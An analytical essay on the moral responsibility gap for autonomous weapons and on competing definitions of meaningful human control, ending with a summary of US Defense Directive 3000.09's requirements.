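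1. Using a weapon in war is permissible only if somebody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody is responsible for an outcome without enough control over it.
3. The programmers of an autonomous weapon do not control what it does once it has learned from experience.
4. The commander who sends it out does not control which targets it chooses.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
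6. Nobody else is responsible in their place.
7. Therefore some of the deaths are nobody's responsibility, and using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by appealing to respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents but objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a responsible person, so one unexplained death would not be enough to rule out a weapon.

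### What programmers can know

Sparrow gives two reasons for not blaming the programmers. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. Also, a machine that learns may act more on its experience than on its original program. Sparrow argues that blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

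The warning moves responsibility from the programmers to the buyer, so it doesn't create a gap. The comparison with parents fits weapons that learn in the field better than those whose software an army freezes after approval. But even frozen software can surprise its makers, because nobody can list in advance every image it will misread.

Engineers can still measure how often the software goes wrong. Matthias anticipates this reply, but argues that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible for one. Yet an engineer can be at fault for releasing software that often mistakes lorries for launchers, even if the error rate won't tell her which lorry it will mistake. Similarly, a drug company can be wrong to sell a drug that causes hallucinations, even if it cannot predict which patients will have them.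 Matthias himself accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers. Programmers therefore escape blame only if they tested the weapon properly, disclosed what they found, and had good reason to think the remaining errors acceptable.

### Commanders and accepted risk

A commander who fires artillery knows that some shells may land off target, and she is responsible if they do. Sparrow considers treating autonomous weapons the same way. He objects that this reduces autonomy to unpredictability. More autonomous weapons would then be less reliable, but armies want smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more often. He thinks the important difference is that an autonomous weapon chooses what it does. Its orders influence that choice without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for it.

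He supports this with the case of child soldiers. Their commanders do not fully control their decisions, but the children are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same case. They hold Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and his adult lieutenants responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. On their view, it is negligent to give someone a task beyond their competence, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. A commander who deploys a weapon that is almost, but not quite, able to tell soldiers from civilians is therefore to blame for the civilians it kills.

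That reply works when the weapon was unfit for its task, but it does not cover a weapon that passed demanding tests and makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because deploying that weapon may not be negligent.

A broader reply is that a commander can control a risk without controlling how it turns out. Suppose she sends a drone to patrol a valley, out of radio contact, with orders to attack any rocket launcher it finds. She controls whether lorries in the valley face the danger of being attacked by mistake, even though she does not control which lorry, if any, the drone attacks. Somebody who drops bricks from a motorway bridge in the dark has no control over which car he hits, and nobody thinks this excuses him, so not choosing the victim is no defence in itself. Unlike him, the commander had a reason for what she did, and if the reason was good and the risk small, she may owe an explanation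 without deserving blame.

Wood (2026) develops a related idea for weapons that nobody can supervise or recall after launch. He argues that commanders keep responsibility by limiting beforehand how and against what a weapon may be used. His example is a thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable but can be adjusted only in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, which is dangerous for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, and the fault lies with the owner, who forgot to plan for the visit. Wood calls a machine used in this way "will-extending" because it carries out what its user has decided. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, which decide in the user's place.

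The owner in this example already knew about his colleague's condition. If a commander restricts a drone to a valley that her staff believe is empty of civilians, and farm workers drive into it an hour later, she has not forgotten anything. Limits make such surprises rarer and give an inquiry a human decision to examine. Whether the commander deserves blame still depends on what she could have known when she set the limits.

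Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest filling the gap by having a person of high standing agree in advance to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general who agreed to this could be obliged to explain a bad strike and resign over it, and that prospect might make her more careful about which weapons she approved. The proposal provides accountability but leaves the gap in moral responsibility open, because promising to take the blame for an error does not make her deserve it if she could not have foreseen the error.

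### Can the machine take the blame?

Sparrow argues that blaming someone makes sense only if punishing them would also make sense, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. An army could destroy the drone that bombed the surrendering soldiers, but this would not punish it, because the drone cannot suffer. If engineers built a machine whose suffering mattered, sending it to war would no longer spare lives, because its destruction would matter the way a soldier's death does. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

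In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) argues that the idea of a harm for which nobody is responsible is incoherent here, because it treats the weapon as making genuine decisions for which it is not responsible. He holds that the decisions belong to the people who built and deployed it. He concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us" in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), an Oxford Uehiro Centre post drawn from the same article.

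Sparrow can answer that it is possible to make real decisions without being fully responsible for them, as a ten-year-old does. But this helps him only if weapons come to resemble children in that respect, and he does not claim that they do yet. He compares the systems of 2007 to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Wood likewise denies that current systems, or those likely to appear soon, are agents. Robillard is therefore right that present weapons decide nothing in the sense that matters for blame.

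If the machine itself cannot be blamed when a weapon kills wrongly, any blame belongs to people, but it may be that nobody is to blame. A dam makes no decisions either, and one may collapse because an engineer cut corners or because of a flood that nobody could have planned for.

### Armies, companies and many hands

An organisation might also be responsible. An army gathers information and can correct its procedures, so it can be at fault for ignoring something its members collectively knew. The philosopher Isaac Taylor has applied this idea of group responsibility to autonomous weapons. The idea challenges Sparrow's assumption that only the programmer, the commander or the machine could be responsible.

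The idea is most useful against the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that none seems to have done enough to deserve blame for it. Suppose the lorry software failed because it had learned from too few pictures of farm traffic. The engineers used the pictures the army sent, the officer who sent them assumed the company would ask if it needed more, and the testers used the same ones. Each made a small, understandable omission, and the three together do not seem to add up to a fault that matches six deaths.

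When many people contribute to a harm, sometimes those responsible exist but are hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that giving one becomes harder as systems grow more complex. Better records can help with this problem, but not when the records are already complete and show that nobody did anything seriously wrong.

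Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, an essay from March 2026, first argues that no single actor can definitively answer for a weapon when developers, operators and the machine share its decisions. It then places responsibility with political officials and generals. The second claim is more plausible, because whoever divides a task is still responsible for how they divided it. The essay cites a commission that settled claims from the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia and awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries caused by landmines. The commission traced the fault to how Eritrea had acted in laying the mines and to its duties after the war, even though no person was involved when each mine exploded.

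That award concerned a state's liability, but moral blame is harder to assign to a state or an army. An organisation can apologise, pay and change its procedures, but it cannot feel guilt. Blaming it can also protect an officer who ignored a warning. Group responsibility is more convincing as an addition to individual blame, covering cases like the missing pictures, than as a replacement for it.

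### When a person approves the cue

Most of this debate concerns weapons that select their own targets. Sparrow notes that a version of the problem remains when a human makes the final decision but relies on a machine for the facts. He describes software that shows a fighter pilot each nearby aircraft as an icon, marked as friend or foe, with its threat level and likely path. The pilot may have only moments to fire. Sparrow asks whether others can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong, but leaves the question open.

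The argument can no longer rest on the claim that nobody chose the target, because the pilot did. It has to rest on the pilot's lack of knowledge instead. Ignorance is a weaker excuse than lack of control, since it fails whenever the person could reasonably have found out more. The analyst who can check the lorry with a second camera has no such excuse if she does not check, though the pilot may have one.

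Matthias discusses a medical version of the problem, in which a program looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but it raises more false alarms as a result. He rejects the safeguard of having an expert confirm each diagnosis, because the program is meant for places with no expert and would not be needed where one was available. He adds that people cannot properly supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. Military cueing software is often intended for those conditions. But many armies use it to save labour where analysts are available, and there the lack of a proper check results from a staffing choice.

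A person who cannot inspect the target may still be able to judge the cue. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had learned in training that a first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, but the system had detected only a few. The system had also been on combat duty for only a year, as Oxford Political Review recounts. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. He succeeded because he knew what an attack should look like and the cue didn't match. An officer has no reason to suspect a false cue that looks exactly like what she expects.

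A responsibility gap can therefore occur when a human approves an attack, but only if she had no reasonable way to test the cue, had no good reason to distrust it, and could not reasonably have refused. If she knew that she could not tell good cues from bad ones and could have waited without losing much, she is to blame for approving the attack.

### The moral crumple zone

An organisation that wants to avoid a responsibility gap can name someone as responsible, but this may create what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish termed a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little real control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputations of the technology and the institution behind it.

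This is the opposite of a responsibility gap, in which nobody is blamed. The same facts can lead to either. Suppose Sparrow's pilot shoots down an airliner that the software had marked as hostile. If investigators conclude that he could not have known better and that nobody else was at fault, there is a gap. If they discipline him because he pressed the button, he becomes the crumple zone. Sparrow anticipated this choice, but he wrote about the officer who orders the weapon's use, not the operator. He concluded that such weapons are unfair either to their potential victims or to the officer held responsible.

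Adding a human approver is therefore a risky way to close a responsibility gap. It guarantees that someone can be blamed, and the institution may then stop looking. In the pilot's case, it would not examine the people who decided how confident the software had to be before it showed a hostile icon, and how much of the underlying evidence the pilot could see. A general who gives a blank check agrees to be held responsible and has the authority to withdraw the weapon. A junior operator usually has not agreed to this and lacks that authority.

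### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller also dispute the premise that somebody must be responsible for every death. In their example, engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and temperatures, and a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, killing people. Making the bridge strong enough to survive would have taken resources that people needed more elsewhere, so Simpson and Müller argue that the deaths are nobody's fault. They call the reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level".

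Under one proposal, regulators would set an acceptable level of risk for autonomous weapons, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. For example, a weapon might attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. The proposal would accept such deaths only if the weapon exposed enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk was as low as the technology allowed.

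They still have to show that the risk is fair to those civilians, who never agreed to it. To do so they compare ways of protecting a population of 20 million, using an example they adapt from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
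| Shifted risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than reducing it equally, but it is objectionable because it puts a million people in greater danger for the sake of the rest. The unequal reduction leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the unequal reduction, since one side's soldiers would face no risk and the other side's civilians would face less than before. They concede that an equal split with the same ten deaths would be fairer, but the technology cannot offer one.

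The comparison assumes that the attacks will happen anyway. Civilians may reasonably object to both kinds of army, and the number of attacks may also change. If soldiers carry out 100 strikes, each with a 5% chance of wrongly killing civilians, we can expect five such strikes. If machines make strikes easier and the number rises to 300, we can still expect nine, even at a lower risk of 3%. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that these weapons might make war too likely and treat that as a separate objection. But it bears directly on their first condition, because the danger that matters to civilians is the total from all the strikes.

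Their distinction between responsibility and blame does more to weaken Sparrow's argument. A company that sells a useful malaria drug is responsible for its rare side effects and may owe compensation, even though it did nothing wrong by selling it. Similarly, an army could owe the farm workers' families an explanation, an apology and money when no individual deserves blame. That would meet much of Sparrow's demand, since the families would learn who decided what and why.

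John Danaher, a philosopher of law, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices in which every option does serious wrong, and blaming them for the result can be cruel. Handing such choices to a machine may spare them. In an earlier piece published by IEET, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, he instead looked to legal doctrines about people who direct the wrongdoing of others as a way to close such gaps. His later argument is more attractive for a doctor who must ration ventilators than for an army. The doctor is trying to save all the patients, whereas in war the relief from blame would go to the side doing the killing. An officer's fear of having civilian deaths on her conscience also helps protect civilians.

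### The version that survives

The most defensible version of the argument concerns an officer who approves an attack based on a false cue that she could not test, from a system that others had built, tested and supplied with reasonable care. Neither she nor they had the knowledge that blame requires. This version does not depend on a machine that makes decisions, so Robillard's objection does not affect it.

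This version assumes that people deserve blame only for what they could reasonably have known and avoided, and that an explanation and compensation from the army would not be enough. It also assumes that nobody was at fault for putting the officer in that position, which will often be false. Somebody decided how many cues she would handle per hour and whether she would see the original images. If her superiors knew that she could not tell a good cue from a bad one, her ignorance does not excuse them. A real gap in responsibility is most likely where no one could have arranged a better check, as when a ship's crew has seconds to respond to an incoming missile.

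Soldiers made honest mistakes long before targeting software existed, and a sentry can shoot a fellow soldier in the dark without deserving blame. But a sentry who mistakes a load of pipes for a rocket launcher because he barely looked is at fault, and the victims' families can blame him. When well-tested software makes the same error, there may be no careless person for them to blame.

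## What makes human control over a weapon meaningful?

Matthias and Sparrow both tie responsibility to control, so anyone who wants people to stay responsible for what weapons do has to say what control consists of. Most of the debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36, a British organisation, introduced in an April 2013 paper on British policy. A minister had just promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the software properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36 asked the government to explain its promise and commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks".

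The demand for meaningful human control rests on two premises, which *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) set out for diplomats meeting in Geneva. First, people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Second, someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control in any real sense. Article 36 (2014) gave the example of a person who presses the button whenever a light comes on and has no other information.

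The premise about force without any control excludes very little. As Article 36 noted, no state is likely to defend a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting to anyone. The premise about the button reaches much further, because it also covers an analyst who approves whatever her software puts in front of her. Neither premise settles how much control is enough. Two examples help to compare the answers that people have given:

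- A ship's defence gun, like the American Phalanx. Its radar detects incoming missiles and it fires at them automatically, because they would hit the ship within seconds. The ship is on the open sea. A sailor has switched the gun to automatic mode, watches it and can turn it off.
- A loitering munition over a town. It resembles the Harpy NG, a newer version of Israel's Harpy that can circle for up to nine hours. It attacks the first enemy radar it detects, and in this example nobody can call it back.

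### Information, time and the size of an attack

In 2013 Article 36 listed three requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects and the reason why anything has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive step to start the attack. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2016) expanded the list to four elements:

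- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology: it responds in expected ways, rarely fails, does no unwanted harm when it does fail, and makes sense to the people who use it in practice.
- Accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings.
- Timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time.
- Accountability for the commander and also for those who build and maintain the system or supply its information.

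Information about the surroundings matters because a weapon can work as designed and still hit the wrong thing. A sensor-fused weapon searches an area for an object that matches a profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match, which might be a tractor or a school bus. The commander can predict the result only if she knows what is in the area. Article 36 therefore argues that a larger area or a longer search always means less control when the surroundings are equally complex. During a long search, people come and go, and the commander's aims may change.

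The phrase "individual attacks" uses "attack" in its legal sense. Duties such as verifying the target apply to each attack, which may include several strikes on several objects. Article 36 fears that armies with autonomous weapons will interpret "attack" so broadly that a single approval covers a whole operation. A commander could then judge the expected civilian harm acceptable overall, even though many of the strikes would be unlawful if judged separately.

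The ship's gun meets these standards well. Few harmless objects fly at a ship as a missile does, the sailor knows what is nearby, and she can turn the gun off. Article 36 accepts that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a small one on land. Roff and Moyes allow another system to intervene when events move too fast for people, so an automatic cut-off might count as timely intervention. But switching the gun on once is more convincing as a human decision if it covers a single missile raid than if it covers a week in which the ship enters a crowded strait.

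The munition does badly on these elements because what stands next to the radar can change many times in nine hours, and nobody can intervene. However, the elements do not show exactly where control stops being meaningful, and Article 36 concedes that they do not settle how much information is sufficient. The munition might be acceptable under the same elements if it searched two streets for five minutes, just after a drone had filmed them.

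### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test in 2018. They built on the idea of "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had developed to explain when people control their own actions. On that view, an action is under someone's control if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Wood quotes the two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived for machines:

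- Tracking: the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.
- Tracing: what the system does must go back to at least one person who understands it and understands their own moral responsibility for it.

A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. A commander may launch a weapon they understand thoroughly, even though it cannot respond to the facts that matter. Or the software may respond to those facts very well, but nobody in the army understands it well enough to answer for it.

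On the open sea, the most important fact is whether a missile is approaching the ship, and the gun satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to that fact. A trained crew satisfies the tracing condition. If an airliner strays towards the ship, there is a decisive reason not to fire, and the gun satisfies tracking only if its software or the sailor recognises the aircraft in time. The munition can satisfy tracing if the commander knows how it works and accepts responsibility for launching it, but it fails tracking because it responds only to radar signals. If the enemy moves the radar next to a school, the munition still attacks, even though the case against attacking is now much stronger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons in general to fail tracking because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires.

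Wood thinks the tracking condition is too demanding. No law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and grenades do not. In his view, a soldier who fires blindly into the air controls the rifle but is using it criminally. By the same logic, a commander who carelessly sends the munition over a crowded town controls the munition but misuses it. Both sides would condemn that launch, so their disagreement about it is partly about words. They disagree in substance when the commander has been careful. Wood could approve her launch if the remaining risk was acceptable, but the munition would still fail the tracking condition.

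The grenade is a weaker counterexample than it looks. A soldier who throws one has usually just looked at the target and can respond to what he sees until a few seconds before it explodes. If "the system" includes the people using the weapon, the soldier with a grenade can meet the tracking condition. During the munition's sixth hour in the air, nobody is looking at the target and responding to what they see.

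### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject a single standard for every weapon. They begin with three roles that people must keep. A person has to be able to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, has to remain open to criminal responsibility if the attack breaks the law, and has to make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, because a machine is not a moral agent. How much control these roles require depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

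1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals set earlier, with no further human involvement.

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 by default, and states could agree on exceptions at level 3 or 4. For example, level 3 might suit a strike that people had already planned, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and time were so narrow that a person had in effect chosen the target. Several missiles fired together at one particular line of tanks count as level 1, even if they divide the tanks among themselves.

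The ship's gun operates at level 4, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow only for defence against objects. They name Phalanx as a weapon whose autonomy is not troubling when it shoots down incoming missiles and shells. But their rules allow exceptions only once states have agreed on them, so until then the default would forbid automatic mode. A gun that also fired at crewed aircraft would not qualify for the exception. This is a practical problem because some existing systems also defend against planes. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences against missiles, rockets or planes.

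The munition is at level 5 and fails. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering as a reason for more control, so a person would normally have to choose the radar. They are almost as strict about Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that can search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator. They call it a borderline case because it cannot loiter, but conclude that the missile selects the target. British experience partly supports them. An early version that could work only this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

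### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC puts more weight on the conditions in which a weapon operates. In May 2021 it called for new binding rules, including bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It would restrict the others in four ways:

- Targets: only objects that are military by nature.
- Duration, area and scale: small enough for people to judge and control a specific attack.
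- Situation: only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Supervision: a person can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

The ship's gun meets all four limits because a missile is plainly a military object, the gun has a short range, no civilians are nearby, and the sailor is supervising. An enemy military radar would be an acceptable target for the munition, but the nine-hour flight, the town and the lack of an off switch breach the other three limits. The ICRC would ban the munition if it targeted soldiers instead of radars, even on a one-minute flight over a desert.

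Limits like these are easier to enforce than a requirement to respond to moral reasons, because a log can record where a weapon flew and for how long, but someone still has to decide how long it may fly over a given place.

### What a veto changes

Human control over the gun is more meaningful than control over the munition on every account so far. The accounts differ more if the munition has a video link and an operator who can abort its dive.

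The operator supplies the missing chance to intervene that Article 36 requires, but she may not have enough information. She could also satisfy the tracking condition by noticing the school, if the picture is clear and she has time to act. Her presence would meet the ICRC's requirement for supervision, but the munition would still be over a town full of civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini would move the weapon only from level 5 to level 4, which they reserve for defence. They worry that supervision will become a formality as weapons get faster, and that automation bias is worse when a person's only role is to override the machine.

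Horowitz and Scharre might accept the munition even without the link. They require informed, conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. They do not require a way to recall the weapon, since armies have long used missiles that nobody can recall. Whether they accepted this one would depend on whether the commander could learn enough about the town before launch to ensure that an attack would be lawful at any point in the next nine hours, which seems unlikely.

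The ICRC's position and the graded model also differ on a supervised munition searching for radars to attack over an empty desert. The ICRC could permit that use if the flight was short enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require a person to select the radar unless states had agreed otherwise. They prefer a strict default because it would also cover weapons that nobody foresaw when drafting the rules.

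### Is the phrase too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, meaningful human control could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to solve a problem without doing so. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, noticed that people were dropping the last three words from "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The shorter phrase left it unclear whether people should control the weapon system, its most important functions or each attack. Human Rights Watch (2016), for instance, defined it as control over selecting and engaging targets.

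Article 36 has described the phrase "meaningful human control" as a placeholder. It argues that "appropriate" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states spelled out what they required. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the ambiguity was useful, because it let governments with different positions discuss the same subject. The law also contains other vague standards, such as the rule of proportionality, which does not fix the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive.

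These replies justify using a loose phrase to open negotiations, but they are less help to an officer who must decide whether nine hours is too long. "Meaningful" does not specify what she should measure, unlike proportionality, which at least specifies which two things to compare. She would need rules for particular weapons and places, such as the exceptions in the graded model or a time limit under the ICRC's approach.

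### Would it ban weapons already in use?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that wants limits on military robots, proposed a stricter standard in 2014. It said a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that armies have attacked places they could not fully observe since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even someone who throws a rock cannot abort the attack. If almost no weapon has ever met the standard, it cannot show what is new about autonomous weapons.

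In his 2026 critique, Wood calls such requirements bans in disguise. He makes the same charge against Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, arguing that requiring control over "individual attacks" would rule out anti-missile defences. It might also rule out ordinary weapons that scatter explosives over an area, if each explosion counted as an attack.

The charge fits the 2014 standard much better than it fits Article 36's position. Article 36 has said since 2013 that one attack can include several target objects, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. Wood himself quotes Roff's later statement that meaningful human control has never been an argument for direct physical control over weapons. Human Rights Watch does conclude that only a ban can guarantee such control, but it campaigns for one openly.

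A weapon's long use is also weak evidence that people control it well enough. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them. In 2014 Article 36 complained that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the target profiles of sensor-fused weapons. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether those weapons are under adequate control or have escaped scrutiny.

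### Control before launch

The most serious objection is that these accounts place control at the wrong moment. Wood borrows the writer Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that it is enough for people to be in the policy loop if they are competent to set the rules.

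His main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by their shape, sound and vibration but can confuse them with bulldozers and farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night when farmers are at home. They can program it to switch itself off after an hour, to avoid attacking anything with certain markings, and to fire only after matching readings from several sensors. The choice of equipment also limits the possible damage, because a drone carrying a single grenade cannot destroy a tower block.

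Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends the same reasoning back to the weapon's development. Developers choose the training data and decide what the operator's screen will show. Commanders set the area, the time limit and the permitted targets. Operators guide, watch and stop the weapon, but they may have the least control of the three groups because they are tired, overloaded or too slow to keep up with the machine. On the ship, whoever decided which tracks the gun would treat as missiles may have more influence over an airliner's safety than the sailor who can switch the gun off.

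Article 36 argued in its first paper that setting parameters cannot be enough to make control meaningful, because a person would set some parameters for every autonomous weapon. A British minister nevertheless relied on this kind of control, assuring the House of Commons that a person is always involved in setting the parameters when defensive systems run automatically (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

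Wood can reply that he asks for more than some parameters, since his users must understand the weapon and foresee its likely effects. But predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this point against the Dutch government, which held that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They accept that planning may work for a known, mapped target, but not for targets that appear unexpectedly or for places where civilians move about. Wood's users can reasonably predict that a field will be free of tractors for an hour after midnight, but nobody can predict as confidently what will be next to a mobile radar in a town nine hours from now. Planning limits the mistakes a weapon can make, and supervision gives people a chance to catch the ones the planners did not foresee.

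Wood's argument is stronger when applied to decision-support systems. He thinks a person who approves recommendations may have less control than one who launches an autonomous weapon. The person launching the weapon has to think about targets, bystanders and limits in advance, whereas the person approving a recommendation sees the machine's answer first, and it influences everything she considers afterwards. Wood argues that if she simply defers to it, she controls nothing, even though she makes every decision to strike. The graded model fits poorly with this argument because it puts choosing from a software-generated list at its second-highest level of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini also require training and software that can explain its suggestions, but their levels alone would not distinguish an analyst who examines the list from one who always picks the top entry.

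Wood's comparison is not entirely fair, because it sets a careful planner beside a careless analyst. A planner can also accept the default settings without thinking, and an analyst can look at the original images before she reads the recommendation. Wood acknowledges that good design and training can keep a support system from replacing its user's judgement. Still, his examples show that the number of human approvals is a poor measure of control.

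### Judgement or control?

Some people prefer the term "human judgement", as the United States does in its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Judgement is the reasoning by which a person decides to use force, while control is the power to affect what the weapon does. A person can have one without the other. An artillery officer may judge a target carefully but cannot influence the shell once it is in the air. Someone who presses a button to fire when a light comes on can withhold fire but has no basis for judging whether to do so.

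One good reason to prefer "judgement" is that it describes what the law requires of people, who must verify targets and weigh civilian harm, without suggesting that someone must steer every weapon until impact. Another is that it suits decisions made at different stages. An engineer who chooses training images exercises judgement about how the weapon will perform, though it would be odd to say that she controls a strike three years later.

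Requiring only human "judgement" has a weakness, because a judgement can go out of date while the weapon is still flying. Article 36 argues that people need some form of control to act on their legal judgements. For example, people cannot fulfil a duty to cancel an unlawful attack if they have no means of stopping it. Negotiators in Geneva have combined the two words in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suggests that some states had come to find "meaningful human control" too political, but he does not think the change of wording is a rejection of the idea.

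Changing the word also leaves open whether the requirement adds anything to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school of thought that treats human control as a principle of design and use that helps armies comply with existing law, and another that holds that a weapon without meaningful human control would be unlawful even if it could obey every existing rule. They do not choose between the two, but they say any useful definition has to deal with accountability, moral responsibility and the danger that a malfunctioning weapon will attack many wrong targets before anyone can stop it.

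The difference between judgement and control matters most when a commander has done her job well. Suppose she studies the town for a day, finds nobody living near the radar and launches the munition. Six hours later, a family takes shelter in the building next door. If sound judgement before launch is enough, the human role was adequate, and if the strike killed the family, their deaths would be a tragic accident. But if people must also be able to act on what they learn later, she should not have launched a weapon she could not call back.

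## What do armed forces require of their own commanders and operators?

Before launching her munition over the town, the commander would have to follow her military's rules on which weapons she may use, who must have tested them and what her operators must know. The United States publishes the most detailed rules of this kind. Most other governments publish a few principles and keep their working orders secret.

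How binding a rule is depends on the document it appears in. A directive is an order to a ministry's staff, and the minister can rewrite it. Doctrine describes how commanders should work, but they may depart from it for good reason. Breaching a statement of principles often carries no penalty. A commander who follows all of these documents can still break the law of war.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands of a weapon

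The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It binds the whole department, from the officials who buy weapons to the commanders who use them. The department can change it without a vote in Congress because it is not a statute. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

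Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the rule does not require a separate judgement for each target, so a commander might exercise hers when she decides to launch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the right level varies with the system, the mission and even the function within a weapon. A gun defending a base against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition in a city. That flexibility is sensible, but it makes it hard to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

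In June 2026 a Defense Department official overstated the directive, telling NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. It sets conditions for weapons that attack without further human intervention, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every attack. The Lieber Institute article also overstates the standard when it says that, in practice, people must be able to override a system when necessary. Under the directive, only "operator-supervised" weapons, such as the ship's gun with a sailor at the switch, must let a person stop an attack. A munition that nobody can recall is still permissible if it passes the other tests.

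To pass those tests, the weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it. It has to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or ask for new instructions. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and check that engineers can quickly reprogram the software. After later changes, they must confirm that the safety features still work. The screen must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the machine does.

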